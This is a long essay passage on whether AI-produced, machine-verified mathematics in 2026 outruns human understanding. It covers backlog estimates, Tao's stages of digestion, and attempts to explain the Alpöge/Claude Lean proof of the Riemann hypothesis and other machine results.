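We can easily confirm that every group satisfies the equation. In a group, z · z⁻¹ has no effect and (u · y)⁻¹ is y⁻¹ · u⁻¹. The part inside the outer brackets therefore reduces to u⁻¹ · x, its inverse is x⁻¹ · u, and multiplying by x leaves u. Proving the converse, that anything satisfying the equation must be a group, is hard. OTTER's proof has only about thirty lines, but Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges the reader to get from one to the next. Breaking the steps into smaller ones makes each easier to follow but makes the proof unmanageably long. McCune chose the question and the program, but nobody planned the proof,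 so a reader who has worked through line two still has almost no idea why line three comes next.

A missing plan makes it harder for people to check whether a proof is correct. Malfatti could send Ruffini objections and get answers. The group theorists' belief that their errors were fixable depended on knowing the overall argument well enough to judge what a given mistake would affect. A formal proof largely removes this problem.

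The loss is more serious for understanding. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas could discard Appel and Haken's text because they knew the strategy and could carry it out better. Abel's proof drew on Lagrange's idea about symmetry. The second-generation classification began with people who had worked on the first. In each case the later version started from a human account of the earlier one's strategy. Someone who has only a machine's proof must first reconstruct its strategy, and cannot be sure that there is a simple one to find. Enayat says that mathematicians usually know a theorem as part of a lineage of people and schools, while an AI-generated theorem may have a perfectly good proof but no history that anyone can decipher.

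We can't tell from the older cases how often this will happen. OTTER searched blindly through equations, while current AI systems have learned from human mathematics and cite lemmas from Mathlib, so their proofs may well contain strategies that a specialist would recognize. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, is one large test of that. The older cases also took decades. Abel's proof came 25 years after Ruffini's, the simplified four-colour proof came 21 years after the original, and the quasithin gap stayed open for about as long. Each of these was a single theorem with people willing to spend much of a career on it, but with a steady supply of machine proofs, the same people would have to divide their time among many.

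## Why might verified mathematics outrun human understanding?

The argument that verified mathematics will outrun human understanding has five premises:

1. AI systems can produce correct proofs faster than people can read them.
2. A computer check does not supply understanding, so people still have to digest each result, which means explaining it, accepting it and teaching it.
3. Digestion takes expert time, and the supply of that time grows slowly.
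4. AI speeds up digestion less than it speeds up proving.
5. People need to understand many of the results that pile up.

If the first four claims are true, the amount of mathematics that has been verified but not yet understood will keep growing. That would be a loss if the fifth claim is also true.

People who argue that verified mathematics could outrun human understanding may mean different things. There may be too many results to read, even if each one is readable. A single proof may be too long for anyone to read. Or a proof may rest on concepts that people cannot grasp however long they study them. The evidence from 2026 is strong for the first possibility, mixed for the second, and thin for the third.

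### Hundreds of results in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. OpenAI says the papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent, figures that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examine in *On mass-produced math*. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42 percent. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day and revised 14 more, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for research mathematics.

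The results were also cheap. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model failed on about ten problems for each one it made progress on, so if failures cost the same, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000 once failures are included. The top of that range is about the cost of a month of an experienced mathematician's time.

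Some of these problems were major. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved in total from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still unproved a century after they were posed. At that rate, one would expect about a third of one problem out of 100 to be solved in six months. AI Impacts used a different list and warns of biases in it, but these could hardly explain a ninetyfold difference.

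Most of the new machine results come with an argument that somebody would have to learn. Counterexamples are easier to digest, because a reader can often check one without learning a new theory. The mathematician Timothy Gowers observed in August that the machines' successes so far were mostly counterexamples, but counterexamples settled only 21 percent of the problems in OpenAI's October release. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

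### Five stages at five speeds

Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at UCLA, explained in a lecture that July why faster proving need not bring faster understanding. In the written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it as problems appear. Pursuing that goal alone produces many false proofs. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Proof generation therefore needs a second stage, verification. But a verified proof may be one that nobody can explain, so a third stage, exposition, is needed. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and use it in their own work.

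In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to neighbouring results and put it in textbooks. The result that there is no formula for the quintic went through this stage as it moved from Ruffini's 500 pages to an undergraduate course. Here, "digestion" means all three stages: exposition, acceptance and canonicalization.

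The stages move at different speeds because different things limit them. Computers can generate proofs and check formal ones, so those stages speed up as computing gets cheaper and models improve. Exposition is harder to optimize because its goal is vaguer than correctness, though Tao expects AI to get better at it. Acceptance depends on people other than the author, mostly unpaid referees and editors, and the author's tools can't do it for them. Canonicalization is the slowest because a whole field has to agree on how to present a result. Tao also considers it the most valuable stage and points out that AI depends on it, because it produces the theories in the models' training data.

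Tao predicts from these differences that work will pile up before every later stage. Unverified proofs will accumulate, then verified proofs without a readable account, then readable papers waiting for referees, and finally published papers that nobody has worked into a theory. He expects mathematics to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" while its journals, prizes and hiring rules are still designed for scarcity.

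Tao asked readers to suppose that AI would soon manage a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks at a reasonable cost. OpenAI's release, seven weeks after the date on the essay, already showed a backlog in formal verification, with more than 200 of its 372 problems lacking a complete Lean proof. A smaller backlog had appeared earlier. Tao mentions dozens of AI-generated proofs submitted to a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has vouched for the proof, and some submitters said they weren't qualified to.

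The evidence for the later pile-ups is weaker because a few months is too short for a result to reach a textbook. Refereeing was also under strain before AI, as Tao acknowledges. But METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv, the main server for mathematical preprints, doubled in some areas in less than 12 months, although it is hard to say how much the extra papers are worth.

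### A backlog with invented numbers

Tao gives no figures for how fast mathematicians digest results, and nobody seems to have measured it. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has 100 experts who can each spare 40 hours a month for new results, and that digesting one result takes 200 hours of their combined time. The field then has 4,000 hours a month, enough to digest 20 results, so no backlog forms if people prove no more than 20 a month.

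Now suppose that AI raises the number of new results to 60 a month. The field still digests 20, so the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 2,400 after five years. Even if no more results arrived, clearing it would take another ten years. In general, if a results arrive each month, each needs h hours, and the field has H hours a month, then after t months the backlog is

t × (a − H/h)

for as long as a is larger than H/h. The table shows some variations, all with invented numbers.

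| Invented scenario | New results per month | Expert hours per result | Digested per month | Backlog after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People prove everything | 20 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| AI proves more | 60 | 200 | 20 | 2,400 |
| AI also halves digestion time | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Digestion time halves, but results double again | 120 | 100 | 40 | 4,800 |
| AI does all but 80 hours of the work | 60 | 80 | 50 | 600 |

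In this example, halving the digestion time halves the backlog, but the backlog still grows. Because the number of results has tripled, AI would have to cut the work to a third of the original figure, about 67 hours per result, to stop that growth. If results keep multiplying, digestion has to speed up at the same rate.

The last row, which matters most for whether AI can keep up, has AI take over everything except 80 hours of refereeing, discussion and agreement among people. The backlog still grows, and no further improvement in the AI will help. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes this point without numbers. A doctoral student can now use AI to test an intuition in a few afternoons instead of months, so AI can prepare people to join a discussion sooner, but it does not speed up the discussion itself. Collas concludes that faster production alone "widens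 the distance between what exists and what is understood".

The number of expert hours could also change, in either direction. Collas recalls that Thurston began his career with a flood of results on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Thurston insisted that plenty remained to be done, but mathematicians had left the subject. In the invented field, if AI has halved the digestion time and a quarter of the experts then leave, the five-year backlog rises from 1,200 to 1,800.

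On the other hand, mathematicians would spend more time digesting results if they gave each other more credit for it. Tao wants less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on exposition and refereeing. That would be a large cultural change, but Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) observes that scientific communities have changed their focus over time, and that mathematicians have not always prized proving theorems as they do now.

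The example understates the problem in one respect, because it treats experts as interchangeable. Grossman once asked a specialist how many people in the world could understand her work, and the specialist answered, "Maybe 20 or 30". A subfield of 25 people with the same 40 hours each could digest five results a month at the original speed, so a single bulk release could occupy it for a year.

### Proofs that nobody has read

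A backlog consists of proofs that someone could read, given time. A stronger claim is that some proofs will be too long for anyone to read.

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, makes this claim in response to OpenAI's proof of 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force the equations can "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. It came with a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole paper.

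Gamburd arranges proofs on a staircase by how much of each one a person has followed. The proofs of Appel and Haken and of Hales are partway up, where people still understood the strategy. Higher up is the Navier–Stokes proof, whose strategy a machine assembled from a human research programme. Nobody has read its text, though people presumably could. One step above that are proofs so intricate, and with so many separate cases, that nobody could understand them in a lifetime. Gamburd expects such proofs "before too long" because developers train models mainly by rewarding proofs that a proof checker accepts, whether or not a person could follow them.

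If a model isn't rewarded for being understood, one pressure towards readable proofs is gone, but others remain. Longer searches use more computing power, which favours fairly economical proofs. Developers also want readable mathematics for their own purposes. Collas relays practitioners' reports that training on the published literature and online forums gave disappointing results, and that AI companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. Developers could also reward clarity directly, although it is much harder to score than correctness.

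Gamburd's account also includes a counterexample. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the same problem with machine assistance, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Using AI had not made their argument hard to explain, but the two of them had followed the work as it developed, and nobody had done that for OpenAI's 166 pages.

The number of lines in a formal proof is also poor evidence that people cannot understand it. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, calculate that Hales's few hundred pages on sphere packing became about half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of basic steps. Even at 1,000 steps an hour, one person would need centuries to read them. Yet Hales's strategy fits in a book, and people have learned it from that book. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is even longer,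 and number theorists had understood that theorem for decades. The size of the Lean file measures how finely someone has divided the argument. Understanding depends on the length of the shortest version from which an expert could rebuild the rest, which nobody can determine from the number of lines.

### Must every proof have a readable version?

Yu and Jia see long machine proofs as the start of a "fourth mathematical crisis". They say the first three came with the discovery of irrational numbers, the paradoxes of infinitely small quantities, and Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems have limits. The new crisis raises the questions of how people can trust a search that nobody could inspect, what counts as understanding an argument that nobody could read in a lifetime, and who checks the programs that check the proofs.

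Lean's independent checkers and verified kernels do much to resolve the questions about trust, but the question about understanding is harder. Yu and Jia suspect that AI proofs are harder to summarize than earlier giant proofs were, because AI proofs often have little visible structure and may be difficult to shorten much. Yu and Jia offer no measurements of this, and they wrote a year before the large proofs of 2026.

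Their remedy is a requirement that they call the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It concerns proofs rather than numbers or sets, which is why they call it a "meta" axiom. In slightly simplified form, it demands that for every reader a and every proof P there is a shortened version Φ(P) such that

- cost(Φ(P)) ≤ β(a),
- D(P, Φ(P)) ≤ δ(a), and
- a accepts Φ(P).

Here β(a) is the effort the reader can put in, D measures how much meaning the shortened version loses, and δ(a) is the most loss the reader will tolerate. A "reader" can be a person or a program. In practice, one might keep the upper levels of a proof and replace the deeper branches with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. For the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, a person would see a summary of the main contradiction, and machines would check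 the rest.

Whether every proof can meet this requirement depends on D, and Yu and Jia admit that there is no standard way to measure it. If the tolerance is generous, every formal proof passes, because the theorem's statement with a note that Lean has accepted the proof is both short and trustworthy. But this tells a reader only that the theorem is true. A reader can use hashes to check that nobody has tampered with the missing part, but not to learn what it contains.

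A stricter D could use the test of abilities described earlier, which would check whether an expert given the shortened version can rebuild the proof and adapt it to a new problem. "Sums of two squares are norms, and norms multiply" passes easily. The short account of the Pythagorean triples proof passes in part, because an expert could use it to set up the search again but could not say why the colouring fails at 7,825. Under this stricter measure, the requirement is a substantive claim about mathematics that may be false. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have no version that is both readable and faithful, in which case mathematics would divide into a part that people can understand and a part that they can't.

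The requirement therefore works better as a publishing rule than as an axiom, because an axiom cannot create a readable version of a proof. Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. On this view, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even after formal verification. Journals could adopt the rule without knowing whether every proof has an explanation, because they would not publish a proof until someone could explain it.

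### Concepts that people cannot grasp

The strongest version of the worry is that even a single short proof might depend on ideas that no human mind can form. By contrast, people could learn the algebra that Newton disliked and the ideas in Heegner's work that other mathematicians overlooked.

In a 2022 essay that Gamburd discusses, Venkatesh imagined a machine called Alephzero that had taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight. He was concerned only with the machine's effects on people, so he left open whether it might reach mathematics that people could never comprehend, a question he compared to a tree falling in an empty forest.

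The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that comes closer to the question. Give a proving program no human mathematics at all, hand it a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan as Ramanujan stated it, and ask whether it is true. The statement is elementary. Multiply out the infinite product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

and look at the coefficient of xᵖ for a prime p. Ramanujan conjectured that its size is never more than 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the coefficient is −24, and the limit is about 90. The known proof goes through Deligne's work on the Weil conjectures and the large body of theory behind it. Sarnak expects the program to fail, because proofs like this one need theories that people built up over generations. If it succeeded, mathematicians might know that the conjecture was true without having any idea why.

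Unlike Sarnak's program, today's systems learn from human mathematics, and so far experts have recognized what they produce. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer is stunned to find his favourite trick, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Another paper in the release proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Collas cites research with a similar finding, that ideas from language models tend to connect existing work more than ideas in human papers do.

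This evidence is biased, because people comment on the proofs in which they recognize something. If a proof contained a concept no human could grasp, no expert could report it, and the proof would at first look like any other unread paper. Systems may also come to rely less on human mathematics. Still, nobody has yet identified a machine proof that specialists studied at length and found to rest on an idea they could not learn.

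### Does anyone need to understand it all?

One reply to this argument is that people never read most mathematics anyway. Specialists write for a few dozen readers, sometimes fewer. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of Erdős's questions went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years before. The people keeping track of the problems hadn't known that these solutions were in the literature.

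Nearly every human proof has been understood by at least one person, its author. Gamburd observes that publishing a result used to announce it, identify who had contributed, and show that somebody understood it. Publishing a machine's result only announces it. Readers who got stuck on a human proof could also write to its author. Collas complains that the manuscripts for ten results that OpenAI released in August name no one who could answer a question or speak at a seminar. Gamburd overstates the change by claiming that for three centuries there was no gap between what mathematicians certified and what people understood, since the classification of finite simple groups is a counterexample. But going from 20 readers who understand a proof to none is a bigger change than going from 200 to 20.

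A better reply is that people need to understand only selected results. The 32 famous problems solved in six months come to about five a month, and the world's mathematicians can surely find a capable team for each. In the invented field, experts could keep up by studying only the most promising 20 of the 60 monthly results. Mathematicians could still use the other 40 as proved facts, much as most of them already use the classification.

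Selecting which results to study is itself difficult because results depend on each other. One major result in OpenAI's release is a solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper is a manageable 62 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two other new results from the same release. Someone who wants to understand the theorem may also have to understand those two results and any new results they rely on.

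Waiting to read a proof can also save work. The paper on zeros with real part above 7/8 is 199 pages long, and the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting" the Riemann hypothesis. About six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which implies the 7/8 result for the zeta function. Anyone who had put off reading the earlier paper saved a lot of work, unless its method turns out to be useful for something else. Four other papers in the release already cite that paper.

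## What happened when people tried to digest the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that primes never stray too far from the average pattern mathematicians expect.

Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", according to Yates. These all became unconditional on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof he had made with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. Alpöge published only a four-page announcement with the proof, so anyone who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true had to start from the code.

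### Lines, files and a joke about pages

The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a page where the Waterloo number theorist Michael Rubinstein collects his own checks and other people's. The code proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function used to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as the primes ending in 7.

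Many people heard a different figure, 250,000 pages. It came from Alpöge, who said in the announcement that a written-out version had passed that length and that posting it would be "obviously inappropriate." *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later Alpöge admitted on X that the number was a joke. He knew he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had made the document as long as possible. "I find big number extremely hilarious," he wrote. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Neither figure measures the Lean code, which would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. The figures are also useless as measures of the argument, since Alpöge added that he bet most of it was unnecessary.

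Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic showed how much of the code was unnecessary by rewriting it with Claude. They posted the result as *grh-lean* in two editions, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, and left the five theorem statements unchanged. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the compact edition, and all six accepted it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, a survey of the first ten days, notes that the readable edition comes with a reading guide.

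More than 99.5 percent of the original lines were dispensable, so most of the length must have come from the way Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof out, not from the theorem. The compact edition is only about an eighth as long as the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but it would still take up 1,500 pages in print. The readable edition would take up 6,000, presumably because people need names, comments and intermediate steps that a kernel can do without.

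### How the proof works

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki divided the argument into fourteen components in his illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Most of the difficulty is in one estimate concerning a weighted count of primes.

For a number y, go through the whole numbers n up to y. Whenever n is a prime p or a power of p, add log p times (y/n − 1). Then subtract y log y − (1 + γ)y, which is roughly what the sum should come to if the primes follow their average pattern. The result is

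G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute about 9.11 in total, and G(10) is about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) can never be further from log 2π, about 1.84, than roughly 0.046 times √y. When y is 10, that allows a gap of about 0.15. The actual gap is about 0.02.

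Every nontrivial zero of zeta adds a wave to G(y), and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part ½ gives a wave that grows like √y. A zero with real part 0.6 would give one that grows like y^0.6, which is ten times √y when y is 10¹⁰ and a hundred times √y when y is 10²⁰. Because a wave goes up as well as down, such a zero would eventually push G(y) far above √y. An upper bound on G(y) is therefore enough to rule out such a zero, without a matching lower bound.

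The ceiling in Naskręcki's summary is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. Strictly, it applies to a combination of several sums like G, with only positive weights, so the wave from a bad zero can't cancel out. The ceiling needs to hold only in windows from Y to Y^(3/2), as long as there are such windows for arbitrarily large Y. It excludes every zero to the right of the line ½, and therefore every nontrivial zero to the left, because the nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line.

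The step from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis uses well-understood analysis. Two kernels have separately checked this step, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption, and a graduate student in number theory should be able to follow it.

Proving that a ceiling exists is much harder. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a version of the Riemann hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial of modest degree that has every solution as a root many times over. This limits the number of solutions because a polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 roots, and at most 4 if each is a triple root. Stepanov could detect repeated roots by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

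Alpöge and Claude instead used long chains of "theta lifts". An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, and a theta lift turns one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in the chain imitates one more repetition of a root. The chain has about √x lifts for primes up to x, or about a thousand when x is a million. Claude proposed that length, which Alpöge picked as the detail most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

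Deriving the ceiling from these chains requires two more bodies of theory, Galois representations and bounds in the style of Kenkichi Iwasawa. Both are specialist subjects, and readable accounts start to become scarce here.

### Where the readable accounts stop

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He could work that fast because Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the text at his direction. He offers it as a working draft and study aid, so he doesn't vouch for it as a finished proof.

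The draft covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from his version of the ceiling, which he calls (M), and from two further estimates, which he proves using published theorems. He does not prove (M) but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses. He proves none of these outright, and he indicates what he takes from the Lean code. He also works through the simplest case in full. It comes from the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve closely connected to the Gaussian integers. According to McBurnett, he followed the draft with a 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof.

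Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account. McBurnett reports that Adriazola lists exactly which steps in it must still be taken on trust. Readers can therefore tell which parts he is prepared to defend, which they can't do with most machine-written mathematics.

On 2 December Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), the first of these accounts to have a single human author and no AI system credited with drafting it. It builds on both Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's exposition. Holtz works with "inert" primes, which stay prime in a larger number system, as 3 and 7 do in the Gaussian integers but 5, which factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), does not. She evaluates a weighted sum over these primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and shows that this thin sample is enough to detect every zero to the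 right of the line. She then puts the remaining arithmetic estimate into a cleaner form but, as she states in the abstract, does not derive it.

Rubinstein and Holtz both explain how a ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither gives a full argument on paper for why there is a ceiling. Holtz's version is shorter and easier to follow, but it mostly clarifies the half that specialists already found familiar.

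Other people have tried to make the code easier to navigate. Naskręcki links 107 of its definitions and lemmas to steps in the argument, a small sample given that the five theorems depend on about 1.5 million, by Rubinstein's count, including those from Mathlib. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a browsable map that shows every file as a rectangle, coloured by area of mathematics. A classifier assigned the areas, and it agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. If files can't be reliably sorted by area, a reader with a particular question will have trouble finding the lines that answer it. The map also marks where each step in Alpöge's account of the discovery seems to be in the code, and labels some of the matches as weak evidence.

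### Does anyone understand it yet?

In the days after the release, Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first impressions of several other experts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Terence Tao saw in it much of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectured links between number theory and symmetry. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling the ideas would take years.

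Alpöge doesn't claim to understand all of it either. He and Claude worked on the problem for months, and he chose the general approach, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he has little mastery of the automorphic forms that the chains of lifts use, and that parts of his summary paraphrase Claude's. He and Tristan Buckmaster could follow their machine-assisted work on fluid equations as it developed, but with the Riemann hypothesis he could no longer follow at the hardest part. Alpöge intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

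The tests of understanding we might use for the two-squares theorem give a mixed result here. Mathematicians can state the main idea briefly. A bad zero would make a weighted sum over primes too large, and chains of theta lifts show that the sum never gets that large. But a newcomer might ask why the chains have to be about √x long. Alpöge's published answer amounts to asking what else the length could be, which won't help anyone who doesn't already see the reason.

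In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that closely resembles zeta, including the mirror symmetry of its zeros, but has some zeros off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail for that function, just as the norm argument fails for sums of three squares. Someone who knows only the proof's strategy can say roughly why. Leonhard Euler discovered that zeta equals a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a web page that Claude wrote for the biologist Casey Dunn, illustrates this product. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has no such product, so there is no sum over prime powers to bound.

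That answer uses only the familiar half of the proof. A question about the estimate, such as what happens to the ceiling if the chains are half as long, would be much harder to answer. Neither Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses nor Holtz's restatement settles it, because both assume what the chains are supposed to provide.

The method has already worked on a new problem. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom adapted it to the extended Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though the result still assumes three published theorems. Adapting a proof this quickly would normally be strong evidence of understanding, but Axiom builds AI for mathematics, so the adaptation may be evidence of what its systems can do and only weak evidence of what people have learned.

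A talk is better evidence of whether people understand the proof, because the audience can ask the speaker to justify a step. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre at Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Thorne specialises in automorphic forms and Galois representations, which are central to the harder half of the argument. The crowd shows how much mathematicians want an explanation, but to show that they have one, several such specialists would need to be able to teach the estimate and answer questions about it.

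There is some reason to expect they will. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and generated his comparison of proofs automatically, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Nuccio and Tao noticed. The Lean and Mathlib communities speak of "new ideas" in the proof, but both claims can be true if the new ideas lie in how it combines existing theories. In that case each theory already has its experts, and number theorists could come to understand the proof collectively, much as group theorists understand the classification of finite simple groups. They still lack anyone who can explain how all the parts fit together. For now, some philosophers deny that it counts as a proof, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

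### A disproof that nine mathematicians rewrote

People have digested at least one important machine result quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about the largest possible number of pairs of dots on a page that are exactly one centimetre apart, and how fast that number grows as one adds dots.

In a square grid with one-centimetre spacing, each dot away from the edge has four neighbours one centimetre away. A finer grid can give each dot more. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a dot well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 grid steps, and the grid can be shrunk until that distance is one centimetre. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more neighbours. For eighty years, mathematicians thought that grids were close to the best possible. The model found a better arrangement by using a part of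 number theory that few people had expected to matter.

Nine mathematicians, one of them a Fields medallist, then wrote what they called a short, digested, human-verified version of the argument. In *The Unlit Proof*, Perera (2026) sees this as a case where people knew a result was true before they understood why, though the delay was short. The problem suited digestion because the disproof depends on a single construction, which people can study directly. It also had the undivided attention of nine leading mathematicians. They vouch for their version, whereas nobody has yet vouched for a complete, readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

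### A paper that differs from its formal proof

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as Lean code with a 166-page paper, which might make it easier to digest than code alone. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the paper and the code do not correspond. As Torres summarizes their argument, when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, we may learn nothing about the written version from a successful check.

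For example, suppose a paper presents a proof of the two-squares theorem with Gaussian integers, but the accompanying Lean file proves the theorem by multiplying out the brackets. Lean would confirm that the theorem is true even if the paper's argument contained a mistake, because the file doesn't use that argument.

Anyone who studies the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes therefore has to check them in the traditional way. The Lean proof guarantees the conclusion but not the steps the reader is trying to learn. Torres points out that the Riemann release avoided this problem because it had no written proof. But the problem returns when an AI drafts an explanation of the code. Rubinstein's and Adriazola's accounts could each contain a plausible paragraph that misdescribes the Lean code, and no kernel would detect the error.

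Torres reports that Tao ranked three results from 20 November by how far people had digested them. A readable proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluid flow, came first, followed by a readable but incomplete account of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. All three relied on AI, so the use of AI cannot explain the differences. Someone had written up the Euler argument for readers, but Alpöge had chosen not to write up the Riemann proof until he understood it better.

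### A human proof that turned out to be circular

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, appeared the same day. Torres recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it after Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that by Masullo's own account the manuscript was far from ready.

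About ninety people then used coding agents to formalize it. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these errors may be fixable, but the group also found that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo could justify that step only by first proving the hypothesis, so the manuscript does not prove it.

Unlike Alpöge's proof, Masullo's manuscript had a human designer who could answer questions about it and an expert who was already reading it, but these advantages did not make it correct. In under two weeks, people learned from the formalization exactly which step contains all the difficulty. A human referee might have needed a year to find that out. Here machines helped people understand why an argument fails, which may be easier than explaining a long argument that succeeds.

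Like Masullo's manuscript, Rubinstein's draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from statements it doesn't prove. The difference is that a complete proof exists in Lean, so only an explanation is missing. But the Lean proof supports Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses only if they match what the code proves. He states them in classical terms rather than in the language of the code, so someone who knows both will have to compare them.

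## How far can a long proof be shortened in principle?

Sernau's team cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 76,000 lines, and nobody knows how much further it could shrink. A shortest proof must exist, but it might have 70,000 lines or 700. Logicians have found some general limits on how short proofs can be, and two papers from 2026 propose explanations for why certain parts of mathematics can be compressed so much. Michael Freedman co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.

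### What a definition saves

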